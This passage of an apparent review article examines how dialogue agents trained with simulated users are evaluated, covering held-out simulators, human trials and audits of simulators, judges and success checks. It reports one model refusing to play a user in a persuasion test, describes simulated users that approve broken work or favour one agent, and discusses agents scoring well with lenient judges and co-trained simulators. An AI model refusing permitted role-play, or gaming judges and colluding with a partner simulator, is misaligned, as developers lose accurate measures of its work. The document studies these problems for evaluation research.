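| Role-player 2 | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-player 3 | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned 1 | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Fine-tuned 2 | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

The agent trained with the simplest role-player scored 88.5 with that simulator and 72.9 with the first fine-tuned one, a drop of 15.6 points. But the untrained agent also scored 7.6 points lower with the fine-tuned simulator, so about half of the drop is because the fine-tuned simulator is harder. Training added 20.0 points with the role-player and 12.0 with the fine-tuned simulator, so 8.0 points of the gain did not carry over.

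The estimate of how much of the gain carried over depended heavily on which simulator was held out. The same agent gained 19.6 points with the second role-player and 16.7 with the third. A developer who had held out only the second would have concluded that nearly all of the gain carried over. The second role-player's opening messages were new to the agent, but all its later messages came from a model that behaved much like the one used in training.

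The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator did best with every test user, although its lead with the first role-player was within the margin of error. It gained at least 20 points in each row, including the three with role-players it had not met. Schatzmann and colleagues found the same pattern in 2005, when agents trained with a better simulator also coped with a worse one. This suggests holding out the demanding users for testing.

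Even two simulators built the same way can give the same agent different scores. The untrained agent scored almost the same with both fine-tuned users, but the agents trained with the second and third role-players each scored 3.5 points lower with the second fine-tuned user than with the first. The reason is unclear. A developer with only one held-out simulator would not have known that the estimate could vary this much.

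Suh and colleagues also found that the gap between the agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator and the one trained with the second role-player could depend on the length of the conversation. When the role-player was the test user, the gap stayed about the same from turn to turn. When the fine-tuned simulator was the test user, both agents did worse in later turns, but the agent trained with the role-player got worse faster, so a test of one or two turns would have missed much of the difference.

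These tests used simulated users the agents had not met, but the scores still came from the two language models that had supplied the training reward. Anything the agents had learned about scoring well with those judges would therefore raise their scores in every row. Suh and colleagues also ran a test with three other models as judges. The agent wrote only the last reply in each of 1,024 recorded conversations with people, and the judges checked that reply against a list of requirements. The untrained agent met 51.1% of the requirements, the agent trained with the simplest role-player met 53.6%, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator met 61.5%.

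The agents rank in the same order as in the cross-play table, but the first role-player's agent gains much less, 2.5 points instead of 12. The two scales differ, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. In a later trial, people who used that agent showed no clear preference for it over the untrained one. The held-out simulators' scores correctly showed which agent was weaker but still overstated the benefit of its training.

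### Nine unfamiliar users

*MIMESIS* tests agents with more unfamiliar users. Its two agents, one trained with GPT-5.5 as the simulated user and the other with the *MIMESIS* simulator, started from the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and learned by the same method. They trained in five environments and were tested in those and three new ones. Five of the nine test users were large general-purpose models, such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and four were smaller models that other researchers built to simulate people.

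On a combined scale, the agent averaged about 18.5 before training, 26.1 after training with GPT-5.5, and 29.5 after training with the purpose-built *MIMESIS* simulator. The *MIMESIS*-trained agent's lead over the GPT-5.5-trained one ranged from 1.5 points when Claude Opus 5 played the user to 4.6 when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. Training with either simulator therefore improved the agent's performance with unfamiliar simulated users, and training with *MIMESIS* improved it more. The results don't include each agent's score with the simulator it was trained with, so they don't show how much performance dropped with unfamiliar ones.

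The results vary a good deal around the averages. The improvement was most consistent in the FunctionGym environment, where the agent trained with *MIMESIS* led by 7.7 to 19.2 points with every user. In the environment based on τ-bench, the closest to booking a hotel, it did better with five of the nine users, the same with two and worse with two. Training with the new simulator may therefore help less with customer service than the averages suggest.

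Results in the new environments were also mixed. In two, the *MIMESIS*-trained agent matched or beat the other agent with all nine users. In the third, TelepathyGym, it did better with four and worse with four. Scores there differ by multiples of 2.44 points, which suggests the test had only 41 tasks. The agent's deficit of nearly 10 points with Claude Opus 5 would then be four tasks.

Claude Opus 5 also refused to play the user in the persuasion environment, and every agent scored zero there. *MIMESIS* notes that these zeros do not measure the agents' ability. A developer who had tested with that model alone could have mistaken its refusal for an agent's complete inability to handle a new user.

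A third agent trained with the *MIMESIS* simulator and also learned from coaching. After each of the agent's replies, the simulator wrote down a private thought and then its next message. A coaching model read both and wrote a short note on how the reply could have been better, and training gave more weight to the words the agent would have favoured if it had seen the note. The average with the nine unfamiliar users rose to 31.1, and the agent improved with all nine, although by only 0.2 points with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Detailed feedback from a single simulator, even when it draws on that simulator's private thoughts, doesn't have to make an agent dependent on it.

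### Varying the user during training

The obvious remedy for overfitting to one simulator is to train with more varied users. The easiest way to do this is to raise the simulator's temperature, as *LOGIGEN* did, but that mostly varies the wording. A user that always volunteers its dates will probably still do so at a high temperature, just in different sentences. *LOGIGEN* calls temperature an initial step and proposes mixing simulators built on different models, adding varied personalities, and letting users interrupt or behave imperfectly.

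Training with varied personalities helped in Suh and colleagues' experiment, but how much depended on the test user. With the first fine-tuned user, the agent trained with the simplest role-player scored 72.9, the one trained with the personality-based role-player 80.3, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator 82.5. Varied personalities therefore closed about three quarters of the gap between the simplest role-player and the fine-tuned simulator. With the second fine-tuned user, the more distant of the two, the scores were 73.0, 76.8 and 82.8, and varied personalities closed less than 40% of the gap.

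Another option is to train with several simulators. MUST, from *One Cannot Stand for Everyone!* (2023), treats the choice of training partner as a bandit problem, in which a program learns by trial which of several options works best. It favours simulators that the agent still handles badly but keeps returning to the others so that the agent doesn't forget how to handle them. Agents trained this way did better than agents trained with a single simulator, including when tested with simulators they had not met. Yu and colleagues' changing population of simulators is based on the same idea.

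Each simulator used in training leaves one fewer for an independent test. A developer with six can train with all of them and have none left for the test, or train with four and hold out two. The kind of variety also matters. In Suh and colleagues' table, the agent trained with one simulator that had learned from people did better with unfamiliar users than the agents trained with any of the role-players, including the role-player with many personalities. One simulator that is sometimes vague may prepare an agent for real customers better than several that are polite and talkative.

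### When a new simulator is not independent

Adding more held-out simulators does little good if they all share the same flaws. Suppose each simulator makes some error in predicting an agent's success with people, the errors are about equally large, and any two have a correlation of 0.5. The average over nine such simulators is then only as precise as the average over

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8

independent ones. Even a thousand of them would be worth no more than two.

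The correlation between real simulators is unknown, but there are signs that it is high. *MIMESIS* found that off-the-shelf models from three companies all made customer-service tasks easier for an agent than real users did.

The most common way to make a test simulator independent is to build it on a different base model, and this can expose some problems. In *LOGIGEN*, replacing DeepSeek with GPT-4.1 revealed a decline that had not appeared with DeepSeek. The agent may have adapted to DeepSeek's wording, which another company's model would not share. Changing the base model is a weaker test of whether the agent relies on a cooperative user, because companies train their models towards the same helpful manner.

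A simulator's training data can matter more than its underlying model. Suh and colleagues' simulators all shared a base model, yet those trained on people's messages still revealed an 8-point loss. In a related experiment, they kept the role-playing method but replaced the underlying model with newer and larger ones from the same family. Agents trained with these simulators met 57.5% and 59.2% of the requirements in the recorded conversations, compared with 57.7% for the original, which was not a significant difference. Changing the simulator's training data raised the figure to 61.5%.

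Changing only the prompt made less difference. The agent lost 3.3 points when it went from the first role-player to the third, which used the same model with different instructions. A new prompt would presumably make more difference if it changed the user's strategy as well as its personality. For example, a simulator told to reveal nothing until asked is a harder test for the hotel agent than one told to sound impatient.

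Links between test simulators and an agent's training can be hard to trace. *MIMESIS* used GPT-5.5 to score its simulator during training, and the rival agent was trained with GPT-5.5 as its user. Of the nine test users, Osim-8B comes from the project that supplied much of *MIMESIS*'s training data, and GPT-5.6 is GPT-5.5's successor. These links don't seem to have decided the result. The *MIMESIS*-trained agent led by 3.6 points with Osim-8B, close to its average lead of 3.4, and by 4.3 points with GPT-5.6, which might have favored the rival agent. Readers can check this only because the paper reports the score for each user separately.

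The simulator's behaviour matters most, and a developer can measure it before the test by counting how often each simulator volunteers a fact, answers a clarifying question or accepts an offer that doesn't meet its goal. Two simulators that do these things equally often provide nearly the same test, even if different companies made them. *MIMESIS* lists several realistic behaviours that a polite language model rarely shows unprompted, such as judging an answer by a standard the user never mentioned, refusing to answer a clarifying question, and adding requirements when the agent has nearly finished.

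A test user can also be useful without being realistic. For the hotel agent, a developer could write a few rules for a simulated traveller who gives the dates, the number of guests and the need for parking only when asked. An agent that had stopped asking would fail with this traveller almost every time, even if it did well with nine fluent language models. The failure rate would not predict how well the agent does with people, because most people volunteer some of this information. To estimate that, the developer has to know how often real travellers leave these facts out.

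## Trials with people

The direct way to learn how an agent does with real travellers is to let some of them use it. In many human evaluations, people only read conversations between the agent and a simulator. In others, they use the agent and either say how much they liked it or try a task whose outcome the researchers check.

### Reading, rating and checking

The earlier hotel agent's score of 90% included a scoring gap of 10 points and a partner gap of 15. A careful reader who knows the simulated traveller's goal and can see the booking could find the scoring gap but not the partner gap, because the agent is still talking to the simulator. The assessors who compared Tseng and colleagues' conversations before and after training had the same limitation.

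Having people use the agent and then rate it replaces both the simulator and the measure of success. If 75% of travellers say they are satisfied, the developer can't subtract that from the judge's 90% to get the partner gap. Some travellers will be happy with a booking for the wrong night because they haven't noticed the mistake, and others will be annoyed by a correct booking that took twenty messages.

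Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) show in *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* how hard such ratings can be to compare. They collected 2,124 conversations in which people worked with an assistant to plan trips, meals, presents or how to learn a new skill, and 1,856 in which a language model played the user. The people rated their own satisfaction, while outside annotators rated the simulated users' conversations. The people also talked to models from several companies, while the simulated users talked only to GPT models. A difference in satisfaction could therefore come from the user, the rater or the assistant. Behaviour is easier to compare, because GPT-4o classified both sets of conversations. People more often worked through a problem step by step, while simulated users more often asked for a complete plan at once, except when choosing presents.

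If people use the agent on tasks with an outcome check, the developer can estimate S(agent, people) as accurately as the check allows. The developer can then find both gaps by running the same check on the simulated conversations.

### A guessing game with human players

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017) ran the closest test of co-trained partners with people in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents With Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Two programs played a game in which the answerer could see a picture and the questioner had to identify it by asking questions. Both programs first learned from recorded dialogues and then practised together. Afterwards they did significantly better than the pair that had learned only from the recordings.

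*Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games* (2017) replaced the questioner with people. The player and the answerer both received a caption for a picture that only the answerer could see. After asking a fixed number of questions, the player guessed at pictures until finding the right one, and fewer guesses meant a better result. People played with two versions of the answerer, one trained only on recorded dialogues and one also trained with reinforcement learning. The second version was better when a program asked the questions, but people did no better with it than with the first.

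The number of guesses is an outcome check, so a lenient judge can't explain this result. The difference was the partner. Das and colleagues had noticed that their trained questioner learned to ask questions the answerer was good at, which made the two a better team, whereas people ask about whatever they want to know. In hotel booking, the equivalent would be a simulated traveller who learns to request only the facts the agent reliably finds.

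The gain may have disappeared even if the answerer picked up no bad habits. Das and colleagues compared a reinforced pair with a supervised pair, so some of the improvement may have come from the questioner, as some of SGA-JRUD's came from its simulator. The caption may also have hidden a real improvement in the answerer, since better answers help little if a player can already rule out most of the pictures from the caption.

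It is also unclear how much of this is due to co-training, because the experiment had no answerer trained with a frozen questioner. Lewis and colleagues' negotiators lost their gains when they negotiated with people, even though their training partner was frozen.

### A 12-point gain that people did not notice

Suh and colleagues' trial shows the same problem with current language models and, again, frozen simulators. Their agent trained with the simplest role-player had gained about 12 points when tested with a fine-tuned simulator that was not used in its training. They then recruited 283 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and tested whether they preferred the agent to the model it was trained from.

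Each participant wrote a blog post, a personal statement or a piece of creative writing. They chose a topic from a list and answered a few questions about it, such as who the audience was, so that they had something definite in mind. They then sent at least five messages, and after each one they saw replies from two anonymous agents side by side. They picked the better reply and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

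The agent trained with the role-player won 50.6% of its comparisons with the starting model, counting a tie as half a win. The 95% interval runs from 46.5% to 54.9%, so Suh and colleagues could not distinguish this result from an even split. The agent trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% against the starting model and 57.3% against the agent trained with the role-player, and both results were statistically significant.

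It is hard to say how far the crossed test overstated the weaker agent's improvement, because a win rate isn't on the same scale as a score out of 100. An agent can win nearly always by being slightly better every time, or win barely more than half the time despite being much better on a few tasks. One rough way to compare the tests is to divide the weaker agent's gain by the stronger agent's gain within each test, counting the gain in a win rate as the number of percentage points above 50%.

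| Test | Role-player's agent | Fine-tuned simulator's agent | Weaker gain as a share of the stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator new to both agents, judges from training | 11.9 | 21.7 | 55% |
| Recorded conversations, new judges, requirements met | 2.5 | 10.4 | 24% |
| Recorded conversations, new judges, win rate above 50% | 5.4 | 18.4 | 29% |
| People, win rate above 50% | 0.6 | 8.1 | 7% |

The share falls by about half between the first row and the next two, before anyone has used the agent. The format changed between these tests, but a good part of the overstatement is plausibly a scoring gap, because the first row's judges had also supplied the training reward.

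It is uncertain whether there was a further loss with people. If the role-player's agent had a quarter of the stronger agent's gain, its win rate would be about 52%, well within the interval. The trial's results are consistent with either no improvement or one too small for the trial to detect.

The tasks may also matter, because the simulated conversations ranged from programming to role play and the trial covered only writing. In the recorded conversations, the difference between the two trained agents was largest in creative writing, at 12.9 points, and not significant in mathematics or coding. The difference might have been smaller in a trial with programming tasks.

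The side-by-side design probably made all the differences smaller. The conversation continued from whichever reply the participant preferred, so each agent often worked from a history that the other agent had partly written. If one agent misunderstood the audience in its first draft, the participant could pick the other draft and keep the mistake out of the history. A participant comparing two replies may also prefer a finished draft to a good question, even if the question would have led to a better draft later. The stronger agent's lead still tended to grow over the conversation.

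These results don't separate the partner gap from the scoring gap, because nobody checked an outcome, and a blog post has no obvious outcome to check. The participants' explanations suggest that they wanted different things. One chose the role-player's agent because its letter was slightly longer, and another chose the starting model because a short post should get to the point.

### The same tasks with real and simulated customers

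*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-5.2 on 165 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, with people in place of the simulated customer. The 451 participants read a description of a customer's situation, such as needing a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and then talked to the agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, for a total of 495 conversations. The same agent then did the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customer.

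The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models, reaching 77.8% with the easiest ones. The partner gap was up to 14.2 points, with the same agent, tasks and success check. The top figure somewhat exaggerates the gap because it is the most extreme of 31, but a difference of this size is about five times the standard error expected from 495 conversations on each side.

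Other researchers had trained four of the models specially to simulate people or write like them, and with all four the agent instead did worse than with people. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because these models were too weak to follow the complicated instructions, not because they were realistic. One of them, UserLM-8B, which Naous and colleagues had trained on real users' messages, sometimes opened the conversation by introducing itself as a customer service agent.

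One task shows how a person can be harder to serve than a model. A customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name, a postcode and, if possible, the order number. GPT-4o, playing the customer, gives its name and postcode in full sentences, explains that it doesn't remember the order number, and completes the return in three turns. The person types a name and a postcode, gets an error, tries a username instead, and later isn't sure which order it was. That conversation takes eight turns. Zhou and colleagues chose the example to illustrate the difference, but the overall counts are consistent with it: 29.0% of people's messages were three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

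Imitating these habits did not make the simulator more accurate. In a small test on 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told the simulator, GPT-5-mini, to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and show frustration after errors. Its calibration error rose from 18 points to 29. This error is the absolute difference between success with the simulator and success with people, calculated for each group of similarly difficult tasks and then averaged. The error between different groups of people was about 8 points on the full set of tasks, so no simulator could be expected to reach zero.

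After each conversation, the participants also said whether the agent had completed their task. Their answers often disagreed with the outcome check. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Some disagreement is reasonable. If company policy forbids a refund and the agent correctly refuses, the database is right but the customer has not got what they asked for. A customer who is told that an exchange has gone through may not know that the agent recorded the wrong item. The benchmark also contains some faulty tasks. Whatever the causes, a trial that collected only ratings would have produced very different results from the same 495 conversations.

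### Which people?

A partner gap also depends on which people take part. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited about 220 participants in the United States and about 40 each in India, Kenya and Nigeria. Each participant did four τ-bench retail tasks with an agent built on GPT-4o.

Before involving any people, the researchers measured how much the choice of simulator mattered. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. This difference of almost 9 points doesn't show which simulator is closer to people.

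The human trial used 18 tasks, chosen by how often the agent had succeeded in five runs with GPT-4o as the customer. There were three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the simulated success rate was 50% by construction. With American participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time. The calibration error was 15.1 points, but the partner gap was only 4.8 points because large errors in opposite directions cancelled out. On the tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulator, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On the tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs, or 60%, it succeeded with people only 39.0% of the time.

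The way Seshadri and colleagues selected the hardest tasks partly explains the result for them. A task that succeeds 20% of the time has a one in three chance of failing five times in a row, so some of these tasks would have done better in a sixth run with the same simulator. Selection is a harder explanation to support for the 39.0% on the middling tasks. The average over all retail tasks was 67.8% with this simulator, so running the middling tasks again should, if anything, have raised their score. However, there were only three tasks at each level, so one unusual task could change the figure considerably.

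The American participants were white speakers of Standard American English and Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. The table covers participants aged 18 to 34, the only age group recruited in every country. The simulated rate is 50% in each row.

| Participants aged 18–34 | Success with people | Simulated rate minus human rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 49.2% | 0.8 points | 13.0 points |
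| US, African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 9.0 points | 18.9 points |
| India | 46.2% | 3.8 points | 18.9 points |
| Kenya | 43.5% | 6.5 points | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria | 43.7% | 6.3 points | 17.6 points |

Each row covers about 160 conversations, so the standard errors are around 4 points. The differences between countries were not statistically significant, but the difference between the two American groups was. Across all ages, the agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. This difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues allowed for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Among people over 55 it was nearly 19 points, although one of those groups had only 22 members. The two groups differed in race as well as dialect, so the trial can't show that dialect alone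 was responsible.

A developer therefore has no single partner gap to measure. The same simulator was almost exactly right, on average, about one group of Americans and about 10 points too optimistic about another. An agent trained with that simulator gets little training that would improve it with the people it already serves worst.

### Stronger models as customers

*MIMESIS* reports an even larger gap with newer models. An agent built on GPT-5.5 succeeded in 63.6% of τ-bench conversations with people, and in 82.4% to 84.4% when GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.8 Flash played the customer. When two small Qwen models without special training for the role played the customer, the agent's success rate was about 15 points lower than with people. Every purpose-built simulator produced a success rate within 10.3 points of the rate with people, and the larger *MIMESIS* simulator had a calibration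 error of 6.9 points.

The human figure in *MIMESIS* is identical to the one that Zhou and colleagues collected with GPT-5.2 as the agent, and the human reference scores for style and behaviour also match theirs, apart from rounding. *MIMESIS* cites their study for its method. If it also reused their human results, the people talked to GPT-5.2 while the simulators talked to GPT-5.5, and part of the gap of about 20 points comes from GPT-5.5 being the better agent.

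The calibration errors fit that explanation but don't prove it. For the three frontier models, they ranged from 18.8 to 20.8 points, the same range as the overall gaps. The two measures can be equal only if the errors all go in the same direction, so these simulated customers seem to have been too easy at every level of difficulty. A stronger agent would produce the same pattern. The comparison among simulators is safer because they were all tested with the same agent. But if people would have succeeded more often with GPT-5.5, the simulators that matched 63.6% were too hard, and the frontier models' errors were smaller than they appear.

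None of these calibration studies involves co-training. The agents had not trained with the simulated customers, and the simulators had not adapted to the agents. The studies measure the partner gap for an ordinary agent when a language model stands in for people, which is a useful baseline. If a co-trained hotel agent did 20 points better with its simulator than with travellers, the developer couldn't attribute the whole gap to co-training, because Zhou and colleagues found gaps of up to 14 points without it. To isolate the effect, the developer would have to train a second agent with a frozen simulator, have similar people use both agents on the same tasks, and see whether the co-trained agent's score fell further between simulator and people.

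### What a human trial can miss

Such a comparison would need many conversations. Suppose two agents succeed with about 65% of travellers, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 5 points between them. By the usual formula, the developer would need about 1,400 conversations with each agent, nearly three times as many as Zhou and colleagues collected in total. Seshadri and colleagues expected four tasks to take 35 to 40 minutes, and Suh and colleagues paid $10 for a session of about that length. At $10 for four conversations, 2,800 conversations would cost around $7,000 before fees. A company could easily afford this once, before releasing an agent, but not for every version it produces during training.

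Reusing participants saves on recruitment but provides less information per conversation. A participant who types in fragments will do so in every task, so the developer learns less about travellers in general from four conversations with one person than from one conversation with each of four people. Participants also get used to the work. Wang and colleagues' participants had 14.5 conversations each on average, and by the last one they were probably better at handling the assistant than most customers would be.

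Paid participants are also pretending. Someone who really needs a hotel on Friday will notice if the booking is for Saturday, while a participant may end the conversation as soon as the agent reports success. Researchers have tried to make the tasks feel more real, though their methods aren't the same as having money at stake. Suh and colleagues let participants choose their topics, and Wang and colleagues asked people to describe their own habits and let them swap a task that didn't suit them.

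Quality control can remove some of the behaviour that makes people difficult. Zhou and colleagues used a language model to discard conversations in which participants had not followed their instructions, made up facts or answered the survey carelessly. The researchers checked the model's decisions on 51 conversations and found that it had wrongly rejected 6 of the 40 good ones. Filtering is sensible because some paid participants make no effort, but real customers also misremember their order numbers and lose track of what they wanted. If the filter removed some of this honest confusion along with the carelessness, the remaining conversations were easier than real ones, and the true partner gap is larger than the trial suggests.

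The tasks in these trials were narrow, covering pictures, short pieces of writing, shopping and flights. Nearly all of the dialogue in the checked trials was in English. Zhou and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to programming, research or medicine.

For co-trained agents, how researchers give participants their goals may matter more than the subject. In Zhou and colleagues' trial, the instructions stayed on the screen next to the conversation. A participant booking a hotel this way could see the dates, the number of guests and the need for parking throughout, and might well copy all of them into the first message. An agent that had stopped asking for missing facts would then do well with people for the same reason it did well with its simulator.

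## Audits of the simulator, the judge and the success check

Few developers can test every version of an agent with people. Between human trials, they rely on the simulator that plays the traveller, the judge that grades the conversation and the success check that inspects the booking. Any of the three can be wrong, so researchers have begun to test them separately, often on cases where they already know the right answer.

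### What an outcome check sees

A τ-bench-style outcome check compares the final database with the correct one and looks for the required facts in the agent's messages. It doesn't use the simulator's messages, so a simulated traveller that has learned to praise any hotel can't raise the score.

A judge that reads the conversation has no such protection. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) describes a simulated phone customer who was trying to send a picture message and announced "Oh! It worked!", although the last test on the phone had failed. A judge with only the transcript would have little reason to doubt the customer, but a check of the phone would reveal the failure.

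An outcome check therefore closes much of the scoring gap, and the rest comes from errors in the check itself. The check does not close the partner gap, because a booking is just as correct when the simulated traveller volunteered every detail. *LOGIGEN*'s agent overfitted to its training simulator even though its reward came from such a check.

### Simulated users that break their instructions

Jain and Sandhu measured how often simulated customers do part of the agent's work. They used GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout and had seven language models play the customer in 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, covering phone support, airlines, shops and banking. Claude Opus 4.8 turned each customer's private instructions into a few pass-or-fail criteria, and a GPT model reviewed the criteria. Claude then graded the conversations without knowing which model had played the customer. A customer counted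 as faithful only if it met every criterion that applied.

The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on the simulated customer. In 24.4% of the conversations where the agent succeeded, the customer had broken at least one instruction.

The simulated customers' most common failure was giving information too early. Every customer had instructions to wait until the agent asked, but one opened a phone-support call with its name and number. Jain and Sandhu counted 480 such failures and 134 in which the customer strayed from its goal. Straying lowered the agent's success rate by about 52 points on average, while early disclosure lowered it by 4. In the median comparison, early disclosure raised the success rate by 3 points.

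The reward barely changes because a fact disclosed early is still true, so the agent can still make the correct booking. But the agent has less to do. In successful conversations with customers who disclosed too much, it made on average 1.06 fewer tool calls (database searches and similar actions) and asked 0.26 fewer questions. An agent in training would get full credit for these conversations, so it would have less reason to learn to ask. Jain and Sandhu did not test this effect on learning, because they did not train any agents.

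In the phone-support results, the reward did not reflect a large difference in how often the simulated customers followed their instructions. The agent succeeded in 94.7% of tasks with either Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini as the customer, but Sonnet followed all its instructions in 47.4% of the conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

The grading also contained mistakes. In phone support the customer has to change settings on the phone, so Jain and Sandhu could compare the customer's actions with the required ones without a judge. The customer skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 23 of these Claude had passed the customer on every criterion. The true share of successes with a violation may therefore be higher than 24.4%.

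Jain and Sandhu stress that a simulator can follow its instructions without behaving like a person. A simulator that always waits to be asked could be harder to serve than real travellers.

### Ten faults planted on purpose

Many tasks have no correct database to compare with. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* studies sessions in which people asked agents to make apps, games, documents and images. In these sessions, the user's reactions are a large part of the evidence about the agent. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built deliberately bad simulators to find out whether existing tests could detect them.

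The researchers began with recorded sessions between real users and agents. For each session, a language model wrote a profile of the user, including their goal, requirements, writing style and conditions for stopping. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the real user's first message and files. The researchers ran each session once with this set-up and once with a planted fault, using the same kind of agent both times. Most faults were changes to the simulator's profile or instructions. For example, to make the simulated user approve broken work, they told the simulator to accept whatever the agent delivered and move on to the next request.

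A measure counted as detecting a fault if it scored normal conversations reliably higher than faulty ones. For measures of single conversations, the 95% interval for the average difference had to lie above zero. For measures of groups of conversations, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues drew 100 sessions at a time, repeated this 200 times, and required the 2.5th percentile of the differences to be above zero.

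They applied this test to measures adapted from three earlier projects. SimulatorArena compares simulators with people in writing and tutoring, VISTA checks whether simulated users stay consistent with their profiles and goals, and SWE-Together replays developers' sessions with coding agents. Each project has several measures and was credited with detecting a fault if any one of them did.

| Planted fault | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
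|---|---|---|---|
| Favours one agent | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Stays dissatisfied whatever the agent does | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Approves broken work | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| Stops early | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| States all requirements in the first two messages | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| Pursues a different goal | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Forgets its requirements | Missed | Missed | Caught |
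| Writes in a different style | Caught | Missed | Caught |
| Switches language | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Helps the agent debug | Caught | Caught | Caught |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each caught six faults, and VISTA caught five. A developer who used all three would have caught every fault except favouritism. The faults caught would include a simulated user who states everything at the start, which is close to the easier user that co-training could produce.

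But the standard for catching a fault is lenient, because a fault counts as caught if one measure moves in the right direction, even if the others move in the wrong one. SimulatorArena caught the simulated user's approval of broken work only through its score for writing style. Its interaction rating rose by about a point when the user approved everything.

The problem is worse when a developer combines a project's measures into a single score. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues calculated the probability that a group of normal conversations would outscore a group of faulty ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance. When every user in the faulty group approved broken work, this probability was 0.00, to two decimal places, for all three combined scores, so a developer who chose simulators by any of them would have picked the faulty users almost every time. Part of the reason is that SWE-Together treats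 fewer corrections from the user as a good sign, which makes sense when grading an agent but not when grading a user who has stopped looking for mistakes.

### How the planted faults resemble co-training

A simulated user who approves broken work is much like the lenient traveller who accepts any hotel. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues also found leniency that they had not planted. In one pair of normal conversations, the simulated user wanted a logo and a banner. One agent made the image files, while the other supplied only text prompts for making them elsewhere. The user called both results perfect.

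A co-trained simulator could come to favour its partner agent because it is rewarded only for conversations with that agent. It may learn to tolerate that agent's usual mistakes without becoming more lenient towards other agents. This would raise the score for that pair only, even if the two programs had no private code and always used ordinary English.

However, nobody trained these simulators together with an agent. The researchers planted the faults through written instructions, so the faults were strong from the start. A learned fault could be much weaker, appear only in certain situations, and leave no instruction for a developer to find. A test that catches the planted faults may therefore still miss learned ones, and a test that misses the planted faults is unlikely to catch weaker ones.

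### Testing a simulator at three levels

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues built their own measures at three levels. The first tests whether agents rank in the same order with the simulator as with real users. A judge labels each user reaction, and the agent gains a point when the user accepts its work or stops, and loses one when the user corrects or rejects it. The second compares simulated and real users as groups, including how often they report bugs, how they react to errors, and how much of the information they provide. The third compares each simulated user with the person it represents on goal, requirements, style and the standards that person used to judge the work.

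This suite caught all ten faults, but its designers built it with those faults in mind. Its result is therefore weaker evidence than the results of the three earlier projects, which other people designed for other purposes.

Only the first level detected favouritism. Agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. SimulatorArena's own ranking measure fell by 0.03 but narrowly missed the favouritism, because its interval just reached zero. The new measure was much better than outside measures at separating normal groups of conversations from groups in which the user always favoured one agent. With a threshold that let through 5% of the biased groups, it kept 98% of the normal ones, compared with 10% for the best outside measure. When the user was biased in only a tenth of the conversations, the new measure ranked a normal group above a biased one with a probability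 of 0.55, barely better than chance.

At the second level, the best measure for detecting approval of broken work compares the mix of things users do, such as reporting bugs and asking for changes. When all the users in the faulty group approved broken work, this measure always rated the normal group as more realistic. When only a quarter did, the probability of that fell to 0.14, so it usually rated the faulty group as more realistic. This is probably because the normal simulator complained more than real people do, and a few users who approved everything brought the average closer to the real one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues give a similar explanation for why stopping early improved some scores, since their normal simulator talked for longer than real users. If co-training gradually makes a simulator more lenient, a test like this could show realism increasing for a while.

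People also had trouble spotting the faults. Shown a normal and a faulty conversation, raters picked the faulty one 56% of the time overall, counting "unsure" as half right. The rate was 66% when the fault was approving broken work and 53% when it was favouritism. Reading a few transcripts is therefore a poor safeguard against either fault.

The researchers then scored six simulators on 351 real sessions. Each level runs from 0 to 100.

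| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Likeness as a group | Likeness to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| SimulatorArena | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| *MIMESIS*, 9 billion parameters | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranked agents best, but the profile-based one built on Sonnet 5 behaved more like real users. The ranking result depends on only nine agents, or 36 pairs. Assuming there were no ties, SimulatorArena's simulator matched the reference order on 30 pairs and the Sonnet 5 one on 26.

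*MIMESIS* came last at ranking agents, although agents trained with it had done well with unfamiliar users. This result fits Bernard and Balog's argument that training and evaluation need different things from a simulator.

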